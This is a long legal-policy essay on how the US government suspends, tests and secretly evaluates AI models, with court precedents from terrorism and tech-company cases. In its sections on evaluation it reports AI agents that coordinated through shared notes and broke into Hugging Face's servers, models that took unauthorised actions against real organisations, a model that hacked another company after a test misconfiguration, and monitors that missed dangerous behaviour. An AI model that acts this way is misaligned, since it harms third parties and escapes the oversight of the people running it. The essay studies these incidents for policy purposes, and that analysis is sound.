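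VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the officials' reasons, so the report is weak evidence about any particular case. If it is right, the government already gets the effect of a suspension without issuing one. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review "final agency action", and a request that a company accepts usually doesn't qualify. The company will also often be the only outsider who knows about the request, and it may not want to sue because it will want its next model approved.

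### Assessments that stay inside the government

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish some of its model assessments. Within about a week of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI continued to test models internally.

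Published assessments were useful in disputes like the one over Fable 5. A developer whose model the government suspends will want to show that the government tolerated the same ability in a competitor's model, and the House members who wrote to Lutnick asked about this. Without public reports, the developer has to run the comparison itself and can't tell whether its test resembles the government's.

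The main deadline under the order passed on 1 August, so the stated reason for the pause has weakened. It is unclear whether officials have let CAISI publish again. The centre still receives sensitive findings. According to VandeHei, the laboratories reported their cryptography results to it and to the NSA.

The voluntary framework was ready on time, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House and agreed to it, but the administration declined to publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Nolan's sources say that it covers state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that present a national security risk. One of them said that nobody had clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit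 a version as close to launch-ready as possible. It is then kept in a high-security environment, where officials log all access and the company's staff may have limited use of it.

One critic, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). This distinction seems right. Developers could train a model to do well on test questions they had seen, and questions about cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. Neither concern applies to rules about who decides or whether a developer may respond to a bad result. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers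 among the things the public did not know.

### The suit to disclose the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the group does not want the classified benchmark or its thresholds. It seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the programme. The complaint also argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

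The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the records despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account of the refusal, describing a letter of 30 October and its attached index. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering the programme's legal authority.

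A draft executive order does little to establish legal authority, because agencies get their powers from Congress. The government can reply that it needs no special power to ask companies to cooperate, but that argument holds only as long as the companies are free to refuse.

The government relies partly on the national security exemption, which protects properly classified documents, to withhold the framework itself. Yet the complaint quotes a White House official who defended the secrecy on 3 August by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The two positions may be compatible, since American rules have long let officials classify some documents after someone has requested them. But a judge will probably want to know when and why officials classified the framework.

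The judge in this case has more power to examine the facts than one reviewing an emergency order. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the court decides *de novo* whether an exemption applies, the agency bears the burden of proof, and the judge may read the documents *in camera*. In practice, judges give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation of why disclosure would harm national security. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. If Protect Democracy wins outright, it will get the rules of the review but no test results.

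### How an evaluation report can mislead

Even when a judge can read a test result, one weak step in otherwise careful testing can make it misleading. The testers choose tasks, try to get the model to do them, and compare its performance with what people could do without it. They then consider the product's safeguards and estimate the harm.

Small samples are a problem. If the model in the opening example gave real help on 6 of 50 dangerous questions, and those were a random sample of what attackers might ask, the true rate could be from about 5 to 24 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Even a model that helped with none of the 50 could have a true rate of nearly 6 percent. Real test questions aren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger than these figures.

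Counting unauthorised actions can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that in July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Nolan, the institute explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. An official who saw only the totals might conclude that Mythos 5 was more than eight times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol, when the difference could come from one bad test run.

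Sometimes a test is set up wrongly. During a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the outside firm Irregular misconfigured the environment, which gave the model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems. Irregular stressed that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running risky software. If an agency suspended the model because it "escapes containment", that finding would be false. But the break-in was real, and a court applying the sufficiency standard might well accept the finding.

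The next difficulty is elicitation, the effort to draw out an ability that a model doesn't show at first. Two honest testers can reach different conclusions about the same model because one tried more times. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will usually look harmless to a tester who tries five times. A tester who tries a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one success, and may then report simply that the model "can" do the task. A reader needs to know the number of attempts and the skill of the people making them, since a result that took experts three weeks is poor evidence of what novices could do.

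Putting too little effort into testing can be a worse error than putting in too much. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, struggling with security tasks in an internal test, began leaving each other notes, which grew into a kind of message board. By July, agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Protect Democracy complaint cites an analysis by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. From about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated and some 700 had joined the attack. A tester who ran one agent for an afternoon would have seen none of this. Attackers have no time limit, whereas government testers get at most 30 days with a model.

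The next issue is the baseline, meaning what other models or ordinary tools already allow. Anthropic's main defence in June was about the baseline, but the executive order doesn't require a baseline comparison. A model is "covered" because it passes a threshold of ability, which doesn't show that suspending it would take anything away from an attacker. The comparison is often easy to make. Nolan's sources say that the framework leaves out open-weight models, but officials can test these without permission because anyone can download them. An agency that suspends a model without checking the open alternatives can't easily claim that it lacked access to them.

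The UK institute had switched off key safety filters for its tests. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do if the filters failed or someone stole the weights, but it is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer can get from the finished product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, show how much a model's capabilities can differ from what a product lets customers do. Results with the filters on go out of date quickly, because a developer can retrain a filter in days. A court that looks only at the administrative record would normally disregard the retrained filter, so the order could remain lawful even after the new filter had removed the reason for it.

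The largest inference is from a test result to actual harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using one of the company's models significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. An agency could truthfully write that the model "finds new attacks on modern encryption", even though neither attack affected any system in use.

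For harm to follow, somebody must want to misuse the ability, get access to it, find a vulnerable target, and act before the defenders fix the weakness. If each of these has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the probability of harm is about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent. The test measures none of the four. An intelligence agency may know a good deal about whether anyone wants to misuse the ability, but the people who ran the benchmark probably don't, and their expertise in testing is a poor reason to defer to them on that question. Courts tend to defer most to predictions, so they may review the prediction of harm least closely even though it has the least testing behind it.

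### When part of a report is withheld

An outside reader can catch some of these faults if given the whole report. Suppose a developer publishes a report concluding that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because the model isn't capable enough and the company monitors it closely. An independent reviewer also reads an appendix that the developer didn't publish, with examples of dangerous behaviour that the monitors missed.

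METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or training. Because of the withheld examples, METR believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

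Someone who read only the public version would reach the same conclusion about the risk but be wrong about the reasons for it. The difference matters because limited ability will no longer be a reason for that conclusion with the next model, while good monitoring might still be one. The example also shows a danger in giving a developer or a court only a gist, because an accurate summary of a report's conclusion can hide how weak one of the reasons for it is.

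In this example the missing material makes the developer look worse. In the Fable 5 dispute it seems to have made the developer look better, since Moussouris read Amazon's report and found the government's response out of proportion. Secret evidence could therefore help or hurt whoever is withholding it. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited them, but a developer facing a classified government report has no comparable way to choose someone to read it.

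### The cryptography request of December 2026

In the most recent case, the government acted without any order, on evidence from the companies themselves. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. VandeHei adds that Google did the same to a lesser extent, and that the private conversations had gone on since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

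The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, describes this as a request to confine the research to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the NSA. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

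It is unclear whether every laboratory complied. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

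The finding is better evidence than most. Companies don't usually volunteer reports that could lead the government to restrict their work, although a laboratory may also want to publicize how capable its models are. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. A second government therefore vouched for the result, which never happened with the jailbreak of Fable 5.

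Despite agreement about the discovery, official statements about its danger differed. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and the same day it stated jointly with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, since a weakness may threaten secrets that must be kept for years without exposing anyone's bank account this week. But under a statute that requires an "imminent" danger, as the invented one does, the first statement would support an order and the second would be the developer's best evidence against it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*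 (2026) reports that the White House repeated the second statement at a meeting with AI companies on 3 December.

At that meeting the companies also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. If officials receive the auditors' reports, the government will have another source of confidential evaluations.

Nobody has had to prove anything about the cryptography findings so far, because a request needs no factual basis or statute. A request works as long as the companies comply, and what happened in June gives them some reason to. The risk for the government is that it depends on laboratories to report weaknesses. If reporting one leads to restrictions, a laboratory may look less hard for the next or take longer to report it.

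If there had been an order, a court might have found these facts easier to check than most secret evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete attack, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A court-appointed expert could do that in a closed room without publishing the method, so secrecy alone wouldn't stop a court from applying the accuracy standard. A theoretical speed-up, like the attack on reduced AES, is harder to verify because even with a computer-checked proof, experts have to confirm that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means. The laboratories haven't disclosed which kind of finding they gave the government, but if the full attack still needs computing power that nobody has devoted to it, there may be no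 code to run.

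## Terrorist designations: review of whether the file supports the finding

A judge can't check an intelligence report by repeating the work, as an expert might with a cryptographic attack. American courts have dealt with this problem for decades in challenges to the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, and their decisions contain the clearest American statement of the sufficiency standard. Much of this law comes from six decisions between 1999 and 2012 in cases brought by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran and an allied council.

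### What section 1189 asks for

Congress set up the list in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Under section 1189 of title 8, the Secretary of State may designate a group after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorist activity, and that this activity threatens American nationals or national security. Congress later extended the second finding to groups that keep "the capability and intent" to engage in terrorism. Once a group is designated, the Treasury can order banks to freeze its American accounts, its members can't enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime.

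State Department staff compile the administrative record. The statute does not require them to warn the group, show it their material or consider its reply, and the staff may use press stories and third-hand accounts. *8 U.S.C. § 1189 Designation of Foreign Terrorist Organizations* also allows the Secretary to consider classified information, which the government can show to a court *ex parte* and *in camera* but need not show to the group.

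The group has 30 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to set the designation aside. Under the 1999 version of the U.S. Code, the designation stays in force while the case is pending. Most of the grounds for setting it aside come from the Administrative Procedure Act. To challenge the evidence, the group must show that the designation lacks "substantial support" in the whole record *or* in the classified submission. Read literally, the "or" lets judges uphold a designation on secret material alone. Congress later used similar wording in a supply-chain statute at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

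Congress may have deliberately chosen "substantial support" over the familiar "substantial evidence". The D.C. Circuit had held in 1973 that a statute requiring "substantial evidence" implies some kind of adversarial procedure at the agency, and the new phrase avoided that implication.

### "No judgment whatsoever"

The first challenge came from the People's Mojahedin, which had an armed wing in Iraq, and from the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Judges usually begin an opinion with the facts, but Randolph (1999), in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State*, wrote that the court could not, and warned that the material he was about to summarise "may or may not be facts". The material included a CIA research paper, Reuters and BBC reports, and a Hong Kong news story about assassinations, some of which the Tigers denied.

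The court upheld both designations. Randolph wrote that its only function was to decide whether the Secretary, "on the face of things, had enough information before her" to conclude that the groups were foreign and engaged in terrorism. The court reached "no judgment whatsoever" on whether that information was true. The record was all hearsay, nobody had tested it in an adversarial hearing, and the groups had been unable to submit evidence of their own. Randolph wrote that the Secretary might be mistaken, depending on the quality of the reports she had received, and that the judges had no way of assessing that quality.

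Randolph treated these defects as reasons why the court could not vouch for the evidence, which the statute didn't require it to do, and did not count them against the designation. He made clear that the court was not lending its reputation to the Secretary's conclusions. Newspaper readers who see that judges upheld a designation may still take the ruling as confirmation that the group did what the government alleges.

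The court would not review the finding of a threat to national security at all. It held that judges have no competence to review foreign-policy judgments, relying on a 1948 Supreme Court decision about overseas airline routes. Randolph wrote that, for all the court knew, the Secretary's view of the threat might be "completely irrational" or exactly right.

The findings in an AI order could divide in the same way. Whether a model wrote working attack code is a factual question, like whether a group planted a bomb. A finding that the model therefore poses an unacceptable risk to national security is closer to the one the court refused to review. The case for refusing review would be strong for Lutnick's finding about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. It would be weaker for a finding that a model endangers life in the United States, because Randolph's reason was that foreign policy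 belongs to the executive.

The 1999 case was also an easy one for the government. Neither group appeared to have any property or presence in the United States, so the court held that they had no constitutional rights, whereas an American developer does have them. The People's Mojahedin also later effectively admitted the central allegation against it, that it carried out armed attacks.

### A right to answer the unclassified evidence

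When Secretary Madeleine Albright renewed the designation in 1999, she added the National Council of Resistance of Iran as another name for the People's Mojahedin. The Council's office in Washington's National Press Building and its claimed interest in a small bank account gave it constitutional rights. Because the government had found that the two organisations were one, the People's Mojahedin had those rights too.

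Sentelle (2001), in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, applied the 1999 test and found enough support for treating the groups as one, but held that the procedure had denied them due process. The government had pointed out that the Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Treasury and notify congressional leaders. Sentelle did not accept this as a substitute for notifying the group.

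Sentelle's main argument is that secrecy justifies withholding classified documents, but not making the group wait until after the designation to see the rest of the evidence. He imagined a letter telling a group that the Secretary was considering designating it, setting out the unclassified evidence and inviting a reply. He could not see how such a letter would damage foreign policy, especially when the group was already on the list.

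The court therefore required the Secretary to notify a group as soon as she had tentatively decided to designate it. She must identify the unclassified items she plans to rely on and let the group respond, at least in writing. She may postpone these steps until after the designation if she shows the court a particular need, but a general appeal to national security is not enough. The exception is a real one, because in 1988 the same court had let the State Department close the Palestine Information Office without a prior hearing.

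Sentelle also explained why later court review could not make up for the missing hearing. The judges would decide only whether the record was adequate, and the Secretary had compiled that record without hearing from the group. The earlier chance to reply therefore matters more when the standard of review is low.

This duty to give notice comes from the Constitution, so the export statute's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not remove it. If the 2001 rule applies to the Fable 5 order, officials had to show Anthropic the unclassified evidence before acting or prove a particular need to wait. Secrecy would be a weak reason for withholding the jailbreak report, because Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak. Urgency would be a stronger reason, although officials had time to telephone four hours before the letter arrived.

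The right to reply did not change the outcome for either organisation. In its reply, the People's Mojahedin admitted to a series of mortar attacks and killings in Iran. Sentelle (2003), in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State*, held that due process required the government to disclose only the unclassified material. Even if that was wrong, he added, the error was harmless because the unclassified record alone gave ample support for the designation.

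The National Council denied that the People's Mojahedin controlled it and submitted numerous affidavits. The State Department accepted some of its minor points but preferred the FBI's account, which drew on a search of a house in Virginia. Agents had found the two organisations' papers mixed together, along with a chart that labelled the Council "The Political Branch". In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2004), Judge Roberts wrote that it was "emphatically not our province" to second-guess which affidavits the Secretary believed. The FBI's evidence looks strong, so the finding may well have been accurate. But even if the Council's affidavits had been much better, the court would still have asked only whether the file supported the finding.

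### The 2010 decision and the delay that followed

In July 2008 the People's Mojahedin asked Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice to revoke its designation. It said it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003. After litigation, Britain removed the group from its list in 2008 and the European Union did so in 2009. The EU's courts require proof that the stated facts are true. Rice refused in January 2009. The group received the unclassified evidence only after her refusal, in a heavily redacted 20-page summary.

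The government argued that the late disclosure had done no harm because the key evidence was classified anyway. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010). Secretary of State Rice had relied on the record as a whole, and a convincing answer to the unclassified evidence might also have changed her view of the classified evidence. The government also complained that it had only 180 days to decide and that declassification was slow. The court replied in a footnote that time constraints "cannot override constitutional constraints."

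They had also noticed problems in the file. One report described possible plans to attack Baghdad's international zone but said that its ultimate sources and their truthfulness were unknown. Another item alleged fraudulent fundraising, with no explanation of whether this counted as terrorist activity or as evidence of an intention to engage in it. The court said it had to decide whether the record gave "a sufficient basis for a reasonable person" to reach the finding. It could not do so without knowing which sources Rice had believed and what she thought they proved, so it told the State Department to explain both.

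This is still sufficiency review, because the Secretary may choose which sources to believe. But an official who has to name her sources can't get a weak report past the judges just by including it in a large file. In an AI case, the Secretary would likewise have to say whether she had accepted the automated grader's count of 46 dangerous answers, and whether she took it to show what novices could do or only what experts could extract.

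The judges left open whether an order could depend critically on classified evidence that the group had not seen. They had never decided this, because the classified record had not been essential to the result in any earlier case under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson, concurring, thought precedent had already settled the matter in the government's favour. She also thought the classified file gave substantial support to the designation, and would have upheld it if she had been confident that Rice had relied on that file alone. A suspension based entirely on a classified benchmark would raise the question directly, since there might be almost no unclassified evidence to disclose.

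The People's Mojahedin stayed on the list after winning because the court, as in 2001, left the designation in force while the State Department reconsidered. Some 600 days later the Department still had not decided, so the group had nothing to appeal. The D.C. Circuit called the delay "egregious" in *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012) and gave the Secretary four months to decide, saying it would set the designation aside if she missed the deadline. It also said her decision would be entitled to "great deference". The State Department removed the group from the list that September.

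A developer could win a similar ruling and gain little from it. If a court left a suspension in place for 20 months while officials redid the procedure, a newer model would probably have replaced the suspended one by then.

### Al Haramain and the problem of harmless error

The case of an Islamic charity in Oregon is closer to that of an American company. In February 2004 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation's Oregon branch while it investigated links to terrorism. It gave no reasons, and its only specific request to the charity was for a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed. Seven months later, a press release disclosed one of three grounds. The charity learned of the other two in 2008.

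The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (Graber, 2012). The court rejected one of the Treasury's three grounds, that a designated man, Aqeel Al-Aqil, controlled the charity, because he had resigned in March 2003 and the record contained no evidence of his involvement after that. Courts reviewing for sufficiency can therefore reject a finding that no evidence supports. The court upheld the designation on the other two grounds, that another designated man sat on the board and that the charity had supported designated persons as a branch of a worldwide network.

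Graber held that the Treasury could use classified material without disclosing it, but had to consider ways of reducing the unfairness. It might provide an unclassified summary (a gist) or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. (British courts use a related device, the special advocate, in closed hearings.) She reasoned that people who don't know the allegation can't correct even a simple factual mistake. The Treasury had argued only that such measures would be too much work, not that a summary would endanger security in this case. The court found that unconvincing, and held that the Treasury had violated due process both by failing to provide a summary and by giving late, incomplete reasons.

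The charity still lost on this point because the court held that the violations were harmless. The charity had to show that, with proper procedure, it plausibly would have changed the outcome. Graber noted that it had known about one important allegation, a donation of more than $150,000 that the Treasury linked to Chechen fighters, and had failed to dispel the Treasury's concerns. After also reading the classified file, the judges were confident that a better procedure would have made no difference.

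That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the purpose of requiring a summary. The charity had to show how it would have answered documents it had never seen, and the judges assessed its chances by reading those documents without its answer. The D.C. Circuit's 2010 approach seems better here, because it allowed that a good reply to one part of the evidence might change how an official read the rest.

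Graber's approach would be easier to apply to a model test, because a gist could give the number of attempts, the grading method and the state of the safeguards without revealing the dangerous questions. The government freezes a charity's money without warning because the charity could otherwise empty its bank account. That reason is weaker for a developer, which can't easily put its model beyond the government's reach while continuing to sell it.

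The charity had more success with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable seizures. The court held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant for the assets, though in an emergency the Treasury could freeze them first and go to a judge afterwards. The court left the remedy to the trial judge, and the Department of Justice (2012) told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the case. The ruling covered only the seizure of an American organisation's assets, and it is doubtful that an order to stop offering a model is a seizure.

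### Does a file that passes tell us anything?

One argument for the sufficiency standard is that judges are poorly placed to decide whether the Secretary's findings are true. They can't interview an informant in Tehran, and they may not recognise which details would expose one. Section 1189 also confines them to the Secretary's record and the classified submission. To decide the truth, a court would have to create a trial procedure that Congress left out, and it might force the government to choose between revealing a source and leaving a dangerous group undesignated.

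But a file that one side assembles will almost always support that side's conclusion. Randolph wrote that the record the Secretary had compiled "not surprisingly" supported her findings. If such files passed review 99 percent of the time when the finding was true and 95 percent of the time when it was false, someone who gave the finding a 50 percent chance of being true should raise that to only 51 percent after a court upheld it. If a proper chance to reply meant that only half of the false findings survived, the same ruling would justify raising it to 66 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the 2001 decision matters even though the judges' test stayed the same.

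The government's record in these cases doesn't show how often courts uphold false findings. Judges would uphold nearly every designation if the standard were too weak, but they would also do so if Secretaries designated only groups that had plainly committed terrorist acts. The People's Mojahedin's admissions fit the second explanation, at least for the early years. The 2008 dispute was harder because it concerned what the group still intended to do. The judges never ruled on whether the evidence in that dispute was sufficient.

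Judge Randolph reasoned that judges had no way of assessing the evidence. That reasoning is much weaker for the many tests of AI models that an expert could repeat. If Congress wrote a statute like section 1189 for AI, judges would have to ignore an expert's repeat of a test, even one that would take only an afternoon. Congress would have chosen that limit, and judges could not justify it on Randolph's ground.

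## Technology companies excluded on security grounds: Ralls, Xiaomi, TikTok and Hesai

In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the National Council of Resistance of Iran had a right to answer the unclassified evidence against it. That right now protects companies as well. Since 2012 the US government has stopped Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, from building wind farms near a Navy range, tried to bar Americans from investing in the phone maker Xiaomi, told TikTok's owner to sell the app or face a ban, and listed Hesai, which makes car sensors, as a Chinese military company. These disputes are closer to the suspension of an AI model than the terrorism cases are, because they involve businesses with customers and contracts, and often a fear of future harm.

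### Ralls: a finding beyond review

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for wind farms in Oregon. Both owners were executives of Sany, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls wanted to install. Three of the sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth site at the Navy's request, but the new site was still inside the airspace.

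The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials who review foreign takeovers, looked into the purchase that summer. Ralls answered its questions and gave a presentation. On 25 July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites, and on 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies within 90 days.

The statute set a low standard of proof. The President needed "credible evidence" leading him to believe that the foreign owner "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". Officials never told Ralls what the threat was or showed it any evidence, so it had to guess at their concern. It argued that many foreign-made and foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near the same airspace, and the government's lawyers conceded that there were other foreign-owned turbines nearby. But Ralls couldn't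 tell whether this comparison answered the government's concern, because it was a strong reply if officials were worried about turbines in general but nearly irrelevant if they were worried about Sany. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

No court examined the finding, because the statute barred judicial review of the President's actions and findings. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Judge Henderson held that such a bar blocks constitutional claims only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress meant it to, and she found none. The National Law Review summarises the result as allowing courts to review the process but not the decision.

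*Ralls* helps a developer facing an order like Lutnick's. The export statute makes the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act inapplicable, while the statute in *Ralls* ruled out any review of the President's decision. Since a due process claim survived that broader bar, one should also survive the bar in the export statute.

The government also argued that Ralls had bought the wind farms at its own risk, since it could have asked CFIUS to clear the purchase beforehand. Henderson rejected this because Ralls owned the companies outright under state law, and the government can't escape its duties by warning that it may take property away. She added that asking for clearance was voluntary, so Ralls had given up nothing by not asking. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skips the voluntary review before release should not lose its right to a hearing afterwards.

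Ralls was therefore entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the President decided. Henderson quoted a 1959 Supreme Court decision that requires the government to disclose its evidence to a person "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". That reason concerns the accuracy of the evidence, but the ruling applied it only to the unclassified part of the file. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* points out that CFIUS still did not have to hand over anything classified.

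The appeals court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond (Justia, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments*, 2014). The two sides settled in 2015, and no judge decided whether the turbines were dangerous.

The trial judge dismissed Ralls's claims against the CFIUS order as moot because the President's order had replaced it after about two months. The D.C. Circuit revived the claims under the exception for brief acts that may recur, so a company in Legion's position could cite that precedent when challenging a short-lived order.

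### Xiaomi: two facts from an annual report

On 14 January 2021, the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker by volume, as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would bar Americans from buying its shares from 15 March and require existing American shareholders to sell within a year. The Department gave no explanation. After Xiaomi sued, the government produced the two-page memo behind the decision.

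To qualify for the list, a company had to be owned or controlled by, or "affiliated with", the Chinese military or a government ministry, or be owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with China's defence industry. The memo cited two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company was investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which have military uses, and its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

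In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the designation three days before the restrictions were due to begin. He accepted that courts owe extra deference in national security cases, but still found that Xiaomi was likely to win on every ground he considered. The memo misquoted the statute, then set out the two facts and declared that Xiaomi met the criteria without explaining why those facts satisfied them.

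Contreras also rejected the Department's reading of "affiliated with". Its lawyers said the phrase could mean having a common purpose or shared characteristics. He held that it meant effective control by another entity, or common ownership or control, and that Xiaomi did not fit this definition, which was close to the one in the Department's own regulations.

He was just as critical of the evidence. Phone makers need 5G and AI to stay in business, and if investing in them justified a listing, the Department could list any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce brand. A local district had nominated Lei, and officials from several ministries had made the final choice.

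Contreras was still applying the sufficiency standard, but he knew what the award was only from a sworn declaration by Xiaomi's co-founder, Bin Lin, not from the Department's memo. The declaration showed that a fact that sounded alarming meant little, much as the chemist's reading of the 46 "dangerous" answers would in the invented AI case. A developer might not get the same treatment, because the government had not opposed the declaration and the case was at an early stage.

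The government's case was unusually weak in other ways. Its lawyer could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state and said the government did not plan to rely on further evidence, so there was no secret file that might have made a judge hesitate to rule against it. The Department had also not used its listing power for almost twenty years, and Contreras was "somewhat skeptical" that serious security interests were at stake.

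Contreras's reasoning about harm would also apply to a developer losing customers every day while its model is suspended. Xiaomi had lost about $10 billion in market value within five weeks, and three large customers had turned away from it. Businesses usually can't get a preliminary injunction for lost money, because a court can award damages later. But the federal government is immune from such damages, so Contreras treated Xiaomi's serious losses as irreparable.

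The Department soon stopped defending its finding. A 20 May filing in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021) contains a joint proposed order that relied on Contreras's reasons.

### TikTok: a prediction by Congress

President Trump first tried to restrict TikTok by executive order in August 2020. Federal courts blocked the order's prohibitions before they took effect because the prohibitions exceeded the President's emergency economic powers. A separate order told ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell its American operations. ByteDance challenged that order too, then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with officials, who judged it inadequate.

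In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days. The main fear was that China's government would force ByteDance to hand over data on TikTok's 170 million American users. Public evidence supported several parts of this fear: TikTok collected a great deal of personal data, Chinese law required companies to assist with intelligence work, and China had spent years gathering datasets on Americans. TikTok could read and answer this public evidence, but it could not see the classified evidence that the government filed in the D.C. Circuit.

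The D.C. Circuit upheld the law under the First Amendment in 2024, and the U.S. Supreme Court did the same in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, then asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

TikTok barely disputed what data it collected or how China might use that data. Instead, it argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court answered that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", since legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. The government's fear only had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet misused the data.

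In *TikTok*, the justices relied on a 1994 case about cable television to defer to Congress's predictions, and on a 2010 case about a law against supporting terrorist groups to respect the government's "informed judgment" on security. Both precedents supported the same outcome because Congress and the executive agreed after years of work on the problem. An official who suspends an AI model overnight could claim deference only to the government's security judgment, unless Congress had already made a finding about that danger.

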